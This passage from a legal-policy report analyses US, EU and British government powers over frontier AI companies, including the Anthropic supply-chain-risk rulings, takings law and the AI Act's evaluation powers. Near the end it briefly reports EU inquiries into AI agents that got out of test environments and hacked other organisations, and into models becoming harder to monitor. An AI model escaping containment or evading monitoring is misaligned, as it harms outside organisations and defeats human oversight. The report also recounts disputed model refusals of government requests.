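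Anthropic answered the technical claims with evidence that the government did not rebut, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once Anthropic has supplied a model for the Pentagon's systems, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or read the military's prompts. The model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

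This evidence is also relevant to the fourth demand, use on changed terms, because it shows that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two contractual limits. If the Pentagon had ignored those limits on its own network, Claude might still have refused some requests, but Anthropic could not have stopped the rest.

Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation, and he had offered several times to help the military switch suppliers. Officials could point to one actual refusal on the record in California, which occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem.

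### The ruling in California

Anthropic filed both its cases on 9 March. In California it claimed that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, denied it a fair hearing, exceeded its authority under section 3252 and acted arbitrarily. It also claimed that the President's order exceeded his powers, and it challenged the other agencies' decisions to drop Claude. Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on almost every claim.

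Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and had largely abandoned the theory about backdoors. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which it based heavily on the company's public criticism.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps, and it admitted procedural errors. Its files did not describe any less intrusive measures that it had considered. Testing each model more thoroughly before use would have been an obvious option.

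The government's own behaviour was the most damaging evidence against its claim that Anthropic was a potential saboteur. Before the dispute became public, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and a contract worth up to $200 million. On 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos Preview, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it.

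Lin also struck down Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. Section 3252 covers sensitive military systems, and it does not let the Pentagon decide which chatbot a contractor's marketing department may use or bar a company from working with civilian agencies. This part of the decision limits the government's leverage most, because the ban would have cost Anthropic far more than the lost military contracts. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it.

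The government won on a few points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps. She also accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In June the Pentagon considered Anthropic's objections and reaffirmed its decision, and the company challenged the reaffirmation too.

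On 25 September the D.C. Circuit rejected both challenges by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by the statute. His conclusion did not depend on the theory about backdoors. Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The dispute over the overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

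Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He concluded that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons and had given it a fair chance to respond. He also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because it supported regulating AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

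The two courts interpreted much the same events differently. Lin treated the CDC refusals as a customer service problem that Anthropic had solved, and the executive's question about the operation as a vague remark that Amodei had cleared up. Katsas took both as evidence that the military could not count on the product. The statutes explain part of the difference, because one applies to "an adversary" and the other to "any person", a term that fits an American company much more easily. A judge who defers to the Pentagon on military needs will also give more weight to its doubts.

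Even so, the majority's reading of section 4713 seems strained. The law lists sabotage, malicious functions and data theft before "otherwise manipulate", and courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific terms before it. Training a model to refuse certain tasks, and telling the customer so, does not much resemble sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats.

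The reasoning could also apply to every frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. A defence secretary could designate a company a supply chain risk whenever its model refused a military request and the company would not promise to change it. The secretary would still have to make written findings, but the court accepted the findings against Anthropic even though the department was negotiating a contract with the company the day after making them. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

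On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to do so because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

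### What the ban can and cannot achieve

For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. According to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the government told the appeals court in September that Lin's decision did not affect the designation under section 4713. The court's ruling later that month left the designation in place. Lin's decision still protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies, and to defence contractors for their non-Pentagon work.

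A ban of this size is a serious but not fatal loss for a company with mostly commercial customers. It failed to secure the fourth demand, since Anthropic kept its two limits despite the designation. It would be much more effective against a company that earned most of its revenue from the military. It may also discourage rivals from asking for similar limits, because they now know that the Pentagon can exclude them for doing so and that one appeals court has approved.

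The threat of a contract ban also gets weaker once the government carries it out. A company that has lost its defence contracts has less to lose by refusing the next demand, and the military has lost a supplier whose abilities Hegseth called "exquisite". An export letter has less of this drawback, because Commerce can lift it within weeks and send another when the company releases its next model.

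### Whether a licensing system already exists

Some lawyers think that these powers have turned the voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409 into something close to a requirement. A developer invited to take part knows that Commerce can take its best model off the market by sending a letter that takes effect the same night, so it treats the invitation as a condition of release. This amounts to the de facto licensing that Conner describes.

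The release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for this view. According to Conner, OpenAI initially limited access to the model because the government asked it to. No published order required this. Together with the messages in which officials approved lists of customers, the release shows the government influencing who may use a new model and when, which is most of what a licensing agency does.

It is harder to show that OpenAI acted out of fear of an export letter. It had reportedly supported the draft order with the longer review period, so it may have been willing to cooperate anyway. It could also have wanted the government's help choosing trustworthy first users for a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative two months before the letter.

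The events of June are stronger evidence, if Sacks described them accurately. Officials asked Anthropic to change or withdraw a model, and when it refused, the government made it withdraw the model, as a licensing system would do to a company that had lost its approval. But the demand came after the release and concerned a specific flaw, so it doesn't prove that the government would punish a company merely for declining a test before release.

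Commerce could explicitly tie an export licence to government testing. It might inform a company that foreign access to its next model needs a licence, then offer one on the condition that government testers can examine the model for 30 days and the company fixes the problems they find. Formally, the company would be agreeing to a condition, not obeying an order to submit to testing. The government would then have the evaluation access that section 705 of the Defense Production Act may not provide. A condition requiring the company to hand over the model's weights would be much harder to defend, since giving the Pentagon a copy does nothing to keep the model from foreigners.

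This method works only on companies that have something to lose abroad. A developer with no customers, such as Safe Superintelligence, would lose no sales, although a control on weights could still cut off any foreign researchers it employs from them. Even an unlawful letter can force a large commercial developer to negotiate, because it may lose more in two weeks without its best product than it could gain by winning in court a year later.

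Under a statutory licensing system, companies would at least know what they had to do. Just Security observes that if the government is unwilling to consider broader safety rules, Commerce may be left with one-off private directives, which leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process if Washington intends to switch models on and off. Amodei had proposed something similar in an essay on AI policy days before the letter arrived. He argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The letter gave the government the power to block models but did not include that protection.

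## Compensation, free speech and search limits

Even if a court finds that a statute authorizes the government's action, the company still has constitutional rights. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. The First Amendment limits its power to compel speech, and the Fourth limits its searches and seizures. The right to payment rarely stops the government from acting, but a free speech claim might stop an order to retrain a model.

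### Weights as property

To claim compensation when the government copies its weights, a company must first show that the weights are property. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) notes that trade secret law is often the only protection AI companies have, because patents cover only some of their inventions and copyright may not cover weights.

The leading case on trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). A company that wanted to sell a pesticide had to give its test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million developing its data. The EPA could use the data to assess a rival's application, and could publish most of the health and safety results. The Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets if state law treats them as property. Whether the EPA's actions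 amounted to a taking depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

- Before October 1972 the pesticide law promised nothing. Monsanto could not reasonably expect lasting secrecy in such a closely watched industry, so later use or disclosure was not a taking.
- From October 1972 to September 1978 the law promised to keep designated trade secrets confidential and not to use them for rivals. Breaking that promise would be a taking unless Monsanto received enough compensation in another way.
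- From October 1978 the law spelled out how the EPA would use and publish the data. A company that submitted data anyway, in return for permission to sell, had accepted those terms.

The promises that come with a demand for information therefore matter a great deal to an AI company. The confidentiality rule in section 705 of the Defense Production Act would help the company, but it knows in advance that the President can lift the rule. If a company volunteers a model under Executive Order 14409, any such promise is in a framework the government has not published.

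The clause also covers only the loss of an advantage over competitors. If the government published test results showing that a model is dangerous, and customers stopped buying it, the company could not recover the lost sales under the Supreme Court's reasoning. The loss would come from what customers learned about the product, not from a rival's use of the secret.

### A copy for the government alone

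It is less certain that the government commits a taking when it copies the weights and keeps them to itself. The Supreme Court wrote in Monsanto that the owner of a trade secret loses its property interest once "others are allowed to use those data", and that it did not matter whether Monsanto could still use them. Both statements favour the AI company. But the EPA was using Monsanto's data to help its competitors, and the Navy does not compete with AI companies. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, distinguished use inside an agency from public disclosure because internal use did Monsanto less harm.

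*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) would give the company a better argument. Under a program to support raisin prices, growers had to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% of it in one year. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes goods, just as it must when it takes land. An AI company would argue that the same rule applies when agents take away a hard drive holding a copy of its weights. The government would reply that the company, unlike the growers, still has its property. A court would probably side with the company, since otherwise officials could take a copy of any secret file without paying, as long as they didn't share it. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

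*Horne* also limits what a licensing law could demand. The government cited the Monsanto case to argue that growers had accepted the scheme by choosing to sell raisins. Chief Justice Roberts answered that selling raisins is not a special benefit the government grants, and that Monsanto's case was about hazardous pesticides and information on their dangers. A frontier model that can break into a bank's network is closer to a pesticide than to raisins in this respect, so Congress could probably require companies to submit safety test results in return for a licence to release one. A licence that required them to hand over the weights for the Pentagon's own use would be much closer to the raisin scheme.

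### Payment comes afterwards

The Supreme Court overturned an injunction that Monsanto had won in the trial court, holding that judges cannot block a taking for public use that is "duly authorized by law" if the owner can sue for compensation later. The owner can usually do so under the Tucker Act, which lets people bring constitutional claims for money against the United States in what is now the Court of Federal Claims. The public-use requirement is hardly an obstacle either, since the Court accepted a scheme that mainly benefited Monsanto's rivals and would surely accept national defence as a public use.

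If no law authorises the taking, a judge can stop it, as in *Youngstown*. To get an injunction, the company has to deny the government's authority, but to get compensation it has to accept that authority. It can't easily pursue both claims at once, partly because 28 U.S.C. § 1500 bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim if the owner already has a suit over the same facts pending elsewhere. A company would normally seek the injunction first and sue for money if it lost, by which time the model might be obsolete.

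The main precedent on temporary seizures is *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951). In May 1943 the government took over the country's coal mines to prevent a strike, and it held Pewee's until October. The mine's managers stayed in charge, but the mine flew an American flag and displayed signs that read "United States Property!" The government later argued that the seizure had been a formality. The Supreme Court disagreed and ruled 5–4 that Pewee should receive $2,241.26 for the losses that government operation had caused. Four of the five justices in the majority reasoned that a government running a business is entitled to the profits and must normally bear the losses. For a seized data centre, those losses could reach many millions of dollars.

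The data centre's customers would probably get no compensation. During the First World War the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for a year, and a firm with a contract to buy some of that steel cheaply sued for its lost profit. In 1923 the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel, not the contract, and so owed the firm nothing. An AI company's customers would face the same problem if the Pentagon used a priority order to put its own work ahead of theirs.

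Musser notes that the government may not have to pay the owner in an emergency. In 1952 the Supreme Court refused to compensate oil companies for depots in Manila that the US Army had blown up as Japanese troops approached. The same reasoning might cover officials who wiped a server to keep an enemy from capturing the model on it, but it would not cover officials who took the model to use it.

When Congress has authorised a federal demand, the Takings Clause is unlikely to block any of the five kinds. It requires the government to pay compensation if it takes a copy of the weights or control of the facilities. The clause adds little for priority orders, because the company already receives its usual price, or for changes in contract terms if the government pays for the service. Companies must normally answer questions without pay. Testing might support a small claim for compensation if it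 tied up expensive servers for weeks.

### What a copy might be worth

Courts base compensation on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, and usually measure that loss by the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. No ordinary market exists for the secret weights of a frontier model, so both sides would have to argue from estimates.

Suppose a company expects to earn $2 billion in profit from its newest model before the model becomes outdated. (The figures here are invented.) The Navy copies the weights, runs them on its own servers and shares them with nobody. It would otherwise have paid the company $150 million for access, and the company would have spent $50 million on computing power to provide it. The company has lost $100 million in profit.

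The company could also claim for the added risk of theft. If a leak would cost it $1.5 billion, and the Navy's copy raises the chance of a leak by two percentage points, the added expected loss is $30 million, which brings the total to $130 million.

The government would call the risk speculative and offer $100 million or less. The company would answer that it spent $1 billion on the model and would never have sold a copy for $130 million. Neither point would help much, because the cost of developing a model is only weak evidence of its value, and courts generally disregard an owner's special reluctance to sell.

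If the weights leaked from the Navy's network, anyone with enough chips could run the model, rivals would offer it cheaply, and the company's expected profit would fall from $2 billion to $500 million. That $1.5 billion loss is more than eleven times the value of the secure copy.

The company might not recover that loss. If Congress had told the Navy to publish the weights, the company could claim the full amount, because destroying a trade secret by publishing it is the kind of taking described in the Monsanto case. But if foreign spies stole the file, the government would argue that the spies took the secret and the Navy was at most careless. Carelessness is a tort, and the Tucker Act excludes torts. A separate law allows some claims for officials' negligence but not for their policy judgments, which might include decisions about how to secure a network. The company could end up with $130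 million for a loss of $1.5 billion, so it should press hard for the $30 million for risk, which may be the only payment it gets for a leak.

### Half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in 2026 that the federal government take 50% of the stock of the major AI companies through what he described as a one-time tax. He argued in the *New York Times* that AI is built on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, and that the wealth it generates "must benefit humanity".

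The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* argues that Sanders' plan to take stock in AI companies would be a taking whatever he called it, because stock is private property and taking part of someone's property, such as half of a house, is still a taking. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, the Supreme Court required compensation even for the small part of a roof that a landlord had to give up for cable television equipment. The article also points out that Sanders wants control of the companies as well as revenue, and an ordinary tax does not provide control.

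The critics are probably right, though their argument gives too little weight to the word "tax". The Supreme Court said in 2013 that taxes are not takings, and Congress can set them very high. But an ordinary tax lets companies decide how to raise the money, while this one would require particular shares with voting rights, which closely resembles the raisin case. Congress could demand cash instead, but a tax on owning stock might then violate the constitutional rule that Congress must divide direct taxes among the states by population.

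Congress could avoid the takings problem by paying for the stock, but half of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $500 billion. A cheaper method, which The Volokh Conspiracy calls less obviously unconstitutional, is to pressure companies into giving up shares, as the Trump administration did with the chipmaker Intel. A government that owned half of an AI company might not need the powers described in earlier sections, since it could help choose directors who would agree to its demands.

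### xAI's challenge to a disclosure law

Public disclosure is a greater risk to companies than a confidential report to officials, because information stops being a trade secret once anyone can read it. Elon Musk's company xAI made this argument against California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including who owns the data, whether it contains personal information and how the developer cleaned it. The law does not require companies to publish weights or source code, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* by CAIDP, a research group that supports the law.

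Musser explains that courts have two tests for a regulation that reduces the value of property without acquiring it. A rule that wipes out the property's entire economic value is automatically a taking. Otherwise, judges weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the "character" of the government's action, which Musser calls often mysterious. Courts have only once struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas, though the two judges in the majority disagreed about which test it failed.

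Massachusetts had offered the companies no compensation, and the Tucker Act covers only claims against the United States. A company therefore has a better chance of an injunction against a state than against a federal agency. Musser advises legislators to include an arbitration procedure for compensation, like the one in the pesticide law, to give courts less reason to strike down the whole scheme.

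On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the company had not identified its secrets precisely enough. xAI conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it did not claim that its own were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without suing, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes, and this probably weakened xAI's case.

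AB 2013 also covers models released since 2022, which could strengthen xAI's claim, according to Mondaq, because developers had no warning of the law when they built them. The Monsanto case weakens that argument. The law before 1972 did not address secrecy, so Monsanto had no right to expect it. xAI could answer that Monsanto chose to give its data to the government, whereas xAI had not given its data to anyone.

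xAI came closer to winning on free speech. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help customers compare products. California therefore had to show that the law directly advanced a substantial interest and went no further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail, which was not enough for a preliminary injunction.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). In a brief for California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil society groups compared the summary to an ingredient label. They want the court to apply a more lenient test, which covers factual and uncontroversial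 statements about a product. By 28 November the court had not published a decision, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger the safety disclosures in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Such a ruling would threaten a confidential federal questionnaire less. Bernal distinguished between making a company address the public, as he found AB 2013 does, and making it report to the government. For the first of the five demands, a free speech claim could therefore block or narrow a duty to publish, but it would rarely excuse a company from answering officials in private.

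### Retraining as compelled speech

The free speech argument over forced retraining starts with a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required an export licence for his encryption program. Ninth Circuit judges treated the source code as speech because programmers read it to exchange ideas, but they did not extend this to object code, which only instructs a machine. The ruling does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher conclude from it that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write to train a model, but not the weights, which nobody can read. Even if the weights were protected, a company could hardly use free speech to stop the government from copying them, because copying does not make the company say anything.

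Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. The law professor Eugene Volokh stresses listeners' rights and observes that the amendment covers even foreign propaganda because Americans may want to hear it. Peter Salib, another law professor, argues that the answers are not protected speech because no person decides to communicate them. Mark and Scher take the middle position that the answers are protected as the user's speech. Neither Volokh's theory nor theirs would help a company much against a Pentagon retraining order, because the Pentagon is the user and wants the answers the model refuses to give.

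The company would do better to claim its own right to decide how the model behaves. It would rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for more analysis, but the majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. A state may not change that selection just to achieve a better balance of views. An AI company likewise decides which requests its model should answer and which it should refuse. Anthropic, for example, has published the principles it trains Claude to follow.

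Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, was unsure whether a human being makes the expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove hateful posts and the tool decides what counts as hateful. Training is even less direct, because developers set general aims and the model often applies them in ways nobody foresaw. The company would have its best case if it had deliberately trained the model to make a specific refusal and could show who decided on it and why.

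Other precedents support each side. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites with a message she rejected. Retraining would similarly require a company's staff to create something they object to. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to write new software. The government would cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court unanimously let Congress require universities that took federal money to give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court reasoned that the law regulated what universities did, not what they said, and that nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the universities' own. Similarly, nobody would mistake a retrained model's answer to a Navy analyst for Anthropic's opinion.

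The outcome may depend on which refusal the government wants to remove. An order to make the model write propaganda concerns words and ideas. An order to make it steer a drone towards a target concerns what a machine does, so a judge would probably see little speech in it. An order to remove all the safeguards would cover both, and a court might uphold only part of it. The free speech claim is uncertain, but it is the company's best chance of permanently blocking a demand that Congress has clearly authorised. It applies mainly to the retraining half of the fourth demand, because a contract clause on permitted uses is much harder to present as expression and a priority order for the existing model doesn't change the model's output.

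### Warrants and subpoenas

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes, but it gives businesses little protection against a written demand for records. An agency can issue an administrative subpoena without a warrant or any evidence of wrongdoing. A 1950 Supreme Court decision requires only that the agency have authority for the inquiry, that the demand not be too vague and that the information be reasonably relevant. A company can refuse to comply and contest the subpoena in court, as it can with the FTC's demands.

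The right to that hearing comes from *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on request, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 5–4 because owners could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they faced punishment. The Court added that the police could use a subpoena instead, and could guard a register until the hearing if they suspected the owner would tamper with it.

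Officials therefore can't enter an AI company, demand its training records and arrest anyone who refuses. They could send a subpoena under section 705 and order the company to preserve the records in the meantime. The Fourth Amendment would delay the first demand somewhat and perhaps narrow the list of documents. Lawyers could raise many objections to a 50-page demand like the FTC's, but the company would probably have to answer most of it.

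Businesses have stronger protection against inspections. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant to enter the private areas of a business if the owner objects. The inspectors do not have to suspect a violation, because a judge can approve an inspection that follows a reasonable general plan. The same rule would probably apply to officials who wanted to run tests on a company's internal servers under section 705, assuming the section allows testing at all. The Fourth Amendment would delay such a test by days or weeks, and could block a surprise one.

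Congress could remove some of this protection by regulating AI more heavily. Inspectors may enter businesses in "closely regulated" industries without a warrant if a statute sets proper limits on the inspections. In *Patel* the Court counted only four such industries: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public. The government could argue that frontier AI does pose such a risk, but the industry is a poor candidate today because it has so few rules of its own. A federal licensing law with regular inspections would make the argument much stronger.

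Copying a model's weights may not count as a seizure, because the owner keeps the original. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that a police officer who wrote down the serial numbers on a stereo had not seized anything, because he had not interfered with anyone's possession of it. The law professor Orin Kerr has argued that copying computer data should count as a seizure, because the government gains control of information that the owner had kept private. The company may not need to prove a seizure, because agents would first have to get into its private servers, which is a search. If that search was illegal, the company could ask a judge to order the copies returned or destroyed.

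A statute that authorises a seizure doesn't automatically excuse officials from getting a warrant. In 1977 the Supreme Court held that tax agents had violated the Fourth Amendment by entering a company's office without a warrant to seize property for unpaid taxes. Soldiers taking over a data centre under a wartime law might claim an emergency, but if they had time to apply for a warrant, a judge could ask why they hadn't. The application would take only a few hours, and in ruling on it, the judge could forbid anyone to copy the weights until the company had been heard.

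## Comparable powers in the European Union, Britain and France

European Union officials can require a company to provide access to its model for testing, which no American statute clearly lets officials do. Britain and France have emergency laws for seizing property that are in some ways broader than the American ones, but neither is known to have used them against an AI company.

### From a question to a fine

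The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market to document them. If a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, the company also has to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

The Commission usually starts by requesting information under Article 91, which lets it ask a company for the documents the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

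If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office may evaluate the model under *Article 92*. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 explicitly allows evaluations, whereas it is open to argument whether the power to inspect property under section 705 of the Defense Production Act includes testing it.

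Under *Article 93*, the Commission may then request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a company meet its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Only a request to reduce a risk expressly requires an evaluation to have raised "serious and substantiated concern". The company can offer its own commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

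Reducing a risk could well require retraining the model. If testers found that a model helped people make biological weapons, the Commission could ask the company to train it to refuse such requests. That would be a version of the fourth demand, but the Commission would be asking for stronger safeguards, whereas the Pentagon wanted weaker ones.

*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in sales could owe €600 million. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading answers, refuses access or ignores a requested measure. The company can see the preliminary findings and respond before the Commission fines it. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

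The Commission gave itself a faster option in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. The four articles do not mention such interim measures, and they authorise the Commission only to write detailed arrangements and safeguards for evaluations and fines. A company that received such an order would probably argue that the EU's legislators never granted the Commission this power.

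### Access to the weights

The July regulation lists weights, which Article 92 doesn't mention, among the kinds of access the Commission may request, along with source code, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system while it runs. Testers may get every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs of what the testers do. That stops the company from learning what the tests look for, but it also removes a record that could reveal a theft.

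The Act refers to access to "the model", and a model consists mostly of its weights. A company might still object that the regulation goes further than the Act, which names only source code, but the objection looks weak.

It is less clear whether the Commission could demand its own copy of a model. The regulation covers "access to model weights", which testers could get on the company's premises, and access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". To demand a copy, the Commission would have to explain why it could not run the same tests on the company's servers. It could use a copy to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, but not for intelligence work.

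These articles also give the Commission no power to enter a building and copy the weights itself, so a company willing to pay the fine, and perhaps to lose the European market, can still refuse access.

### The first requests

The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a year after the duties took effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI has amended parts of the Act, but the Commission's consolidated text from July 2026 shows no changes to these four articles. Companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

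The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they would stop humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor customers' use. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not answering.

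By October the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Office later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

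On 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information", so it had not yet used its power to test either company's models.

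Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the two incidents under inquiry, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. However, people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act has much the same gap as the American rules and does not cover some of the most dangerous things a company does with a model before release.

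Europe struggled to get access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that in May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access. A spokesperson promised that the Commission would secure access "if needed" once its powers took effect. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 by September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners.

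The new powers may have encouraged Anthropic to cooperate, but they would not have entitled ENISA to use Mythos to repair European networks. Article 92 is for evaluating a model, and the AI Act has no equivalent of a rated order that an agency could use to make a developer supply it as a customer.

### Emergency regulations in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models by agreement with the companies. If a company refused, ministers would have to turn to older powers, and the broadest are in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004.

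Under that Act the government can make emergency regulations that do anything an Act of Parliament could. They can provide for the "requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)". They could also name model weights, so they would avoid the question under the American plant laws of whether weights count as "articles" or "supplies".

However, the new rules can be made only if an emergency has begun or is about to begin. An emergency means a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. A threat to human welfare counts only if it may cause one of a list of harms, such as loss of life or disruption to energy, money or communications. The rules must also be urgently necessary to deal with the emergency, existing law must be inadequate or too slow, and each measure must be proportionate.

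A general wish to keep up with China would not qualify, but a cyberattack that was shutting down the power grid would. If only one company's model could find the flaw the attackers were using, ministers could order the company to run the model for them, and might be able to requisition the weights if that was not enough.

Parliament tightly controls the regulations. Ministers must present them as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they last at most 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. Lapsing does not undo what officials have already done, so the company might not get its copy back. The government would, however, need other authority to keep using it.

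The Act also caps prison sentences for disobedience at three months, much lighter than the American penalties. Its regulations cannot ban strikes, so if ministers ordered engineers to help, the engineers might be able to refuse collectively.

Courts can quash emergency regulations that violate human rights, including the right to property, which normally requires the state to pay for what it takes. The government has been reluctant to use the Act. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it relied on public health law and a new statute instead.

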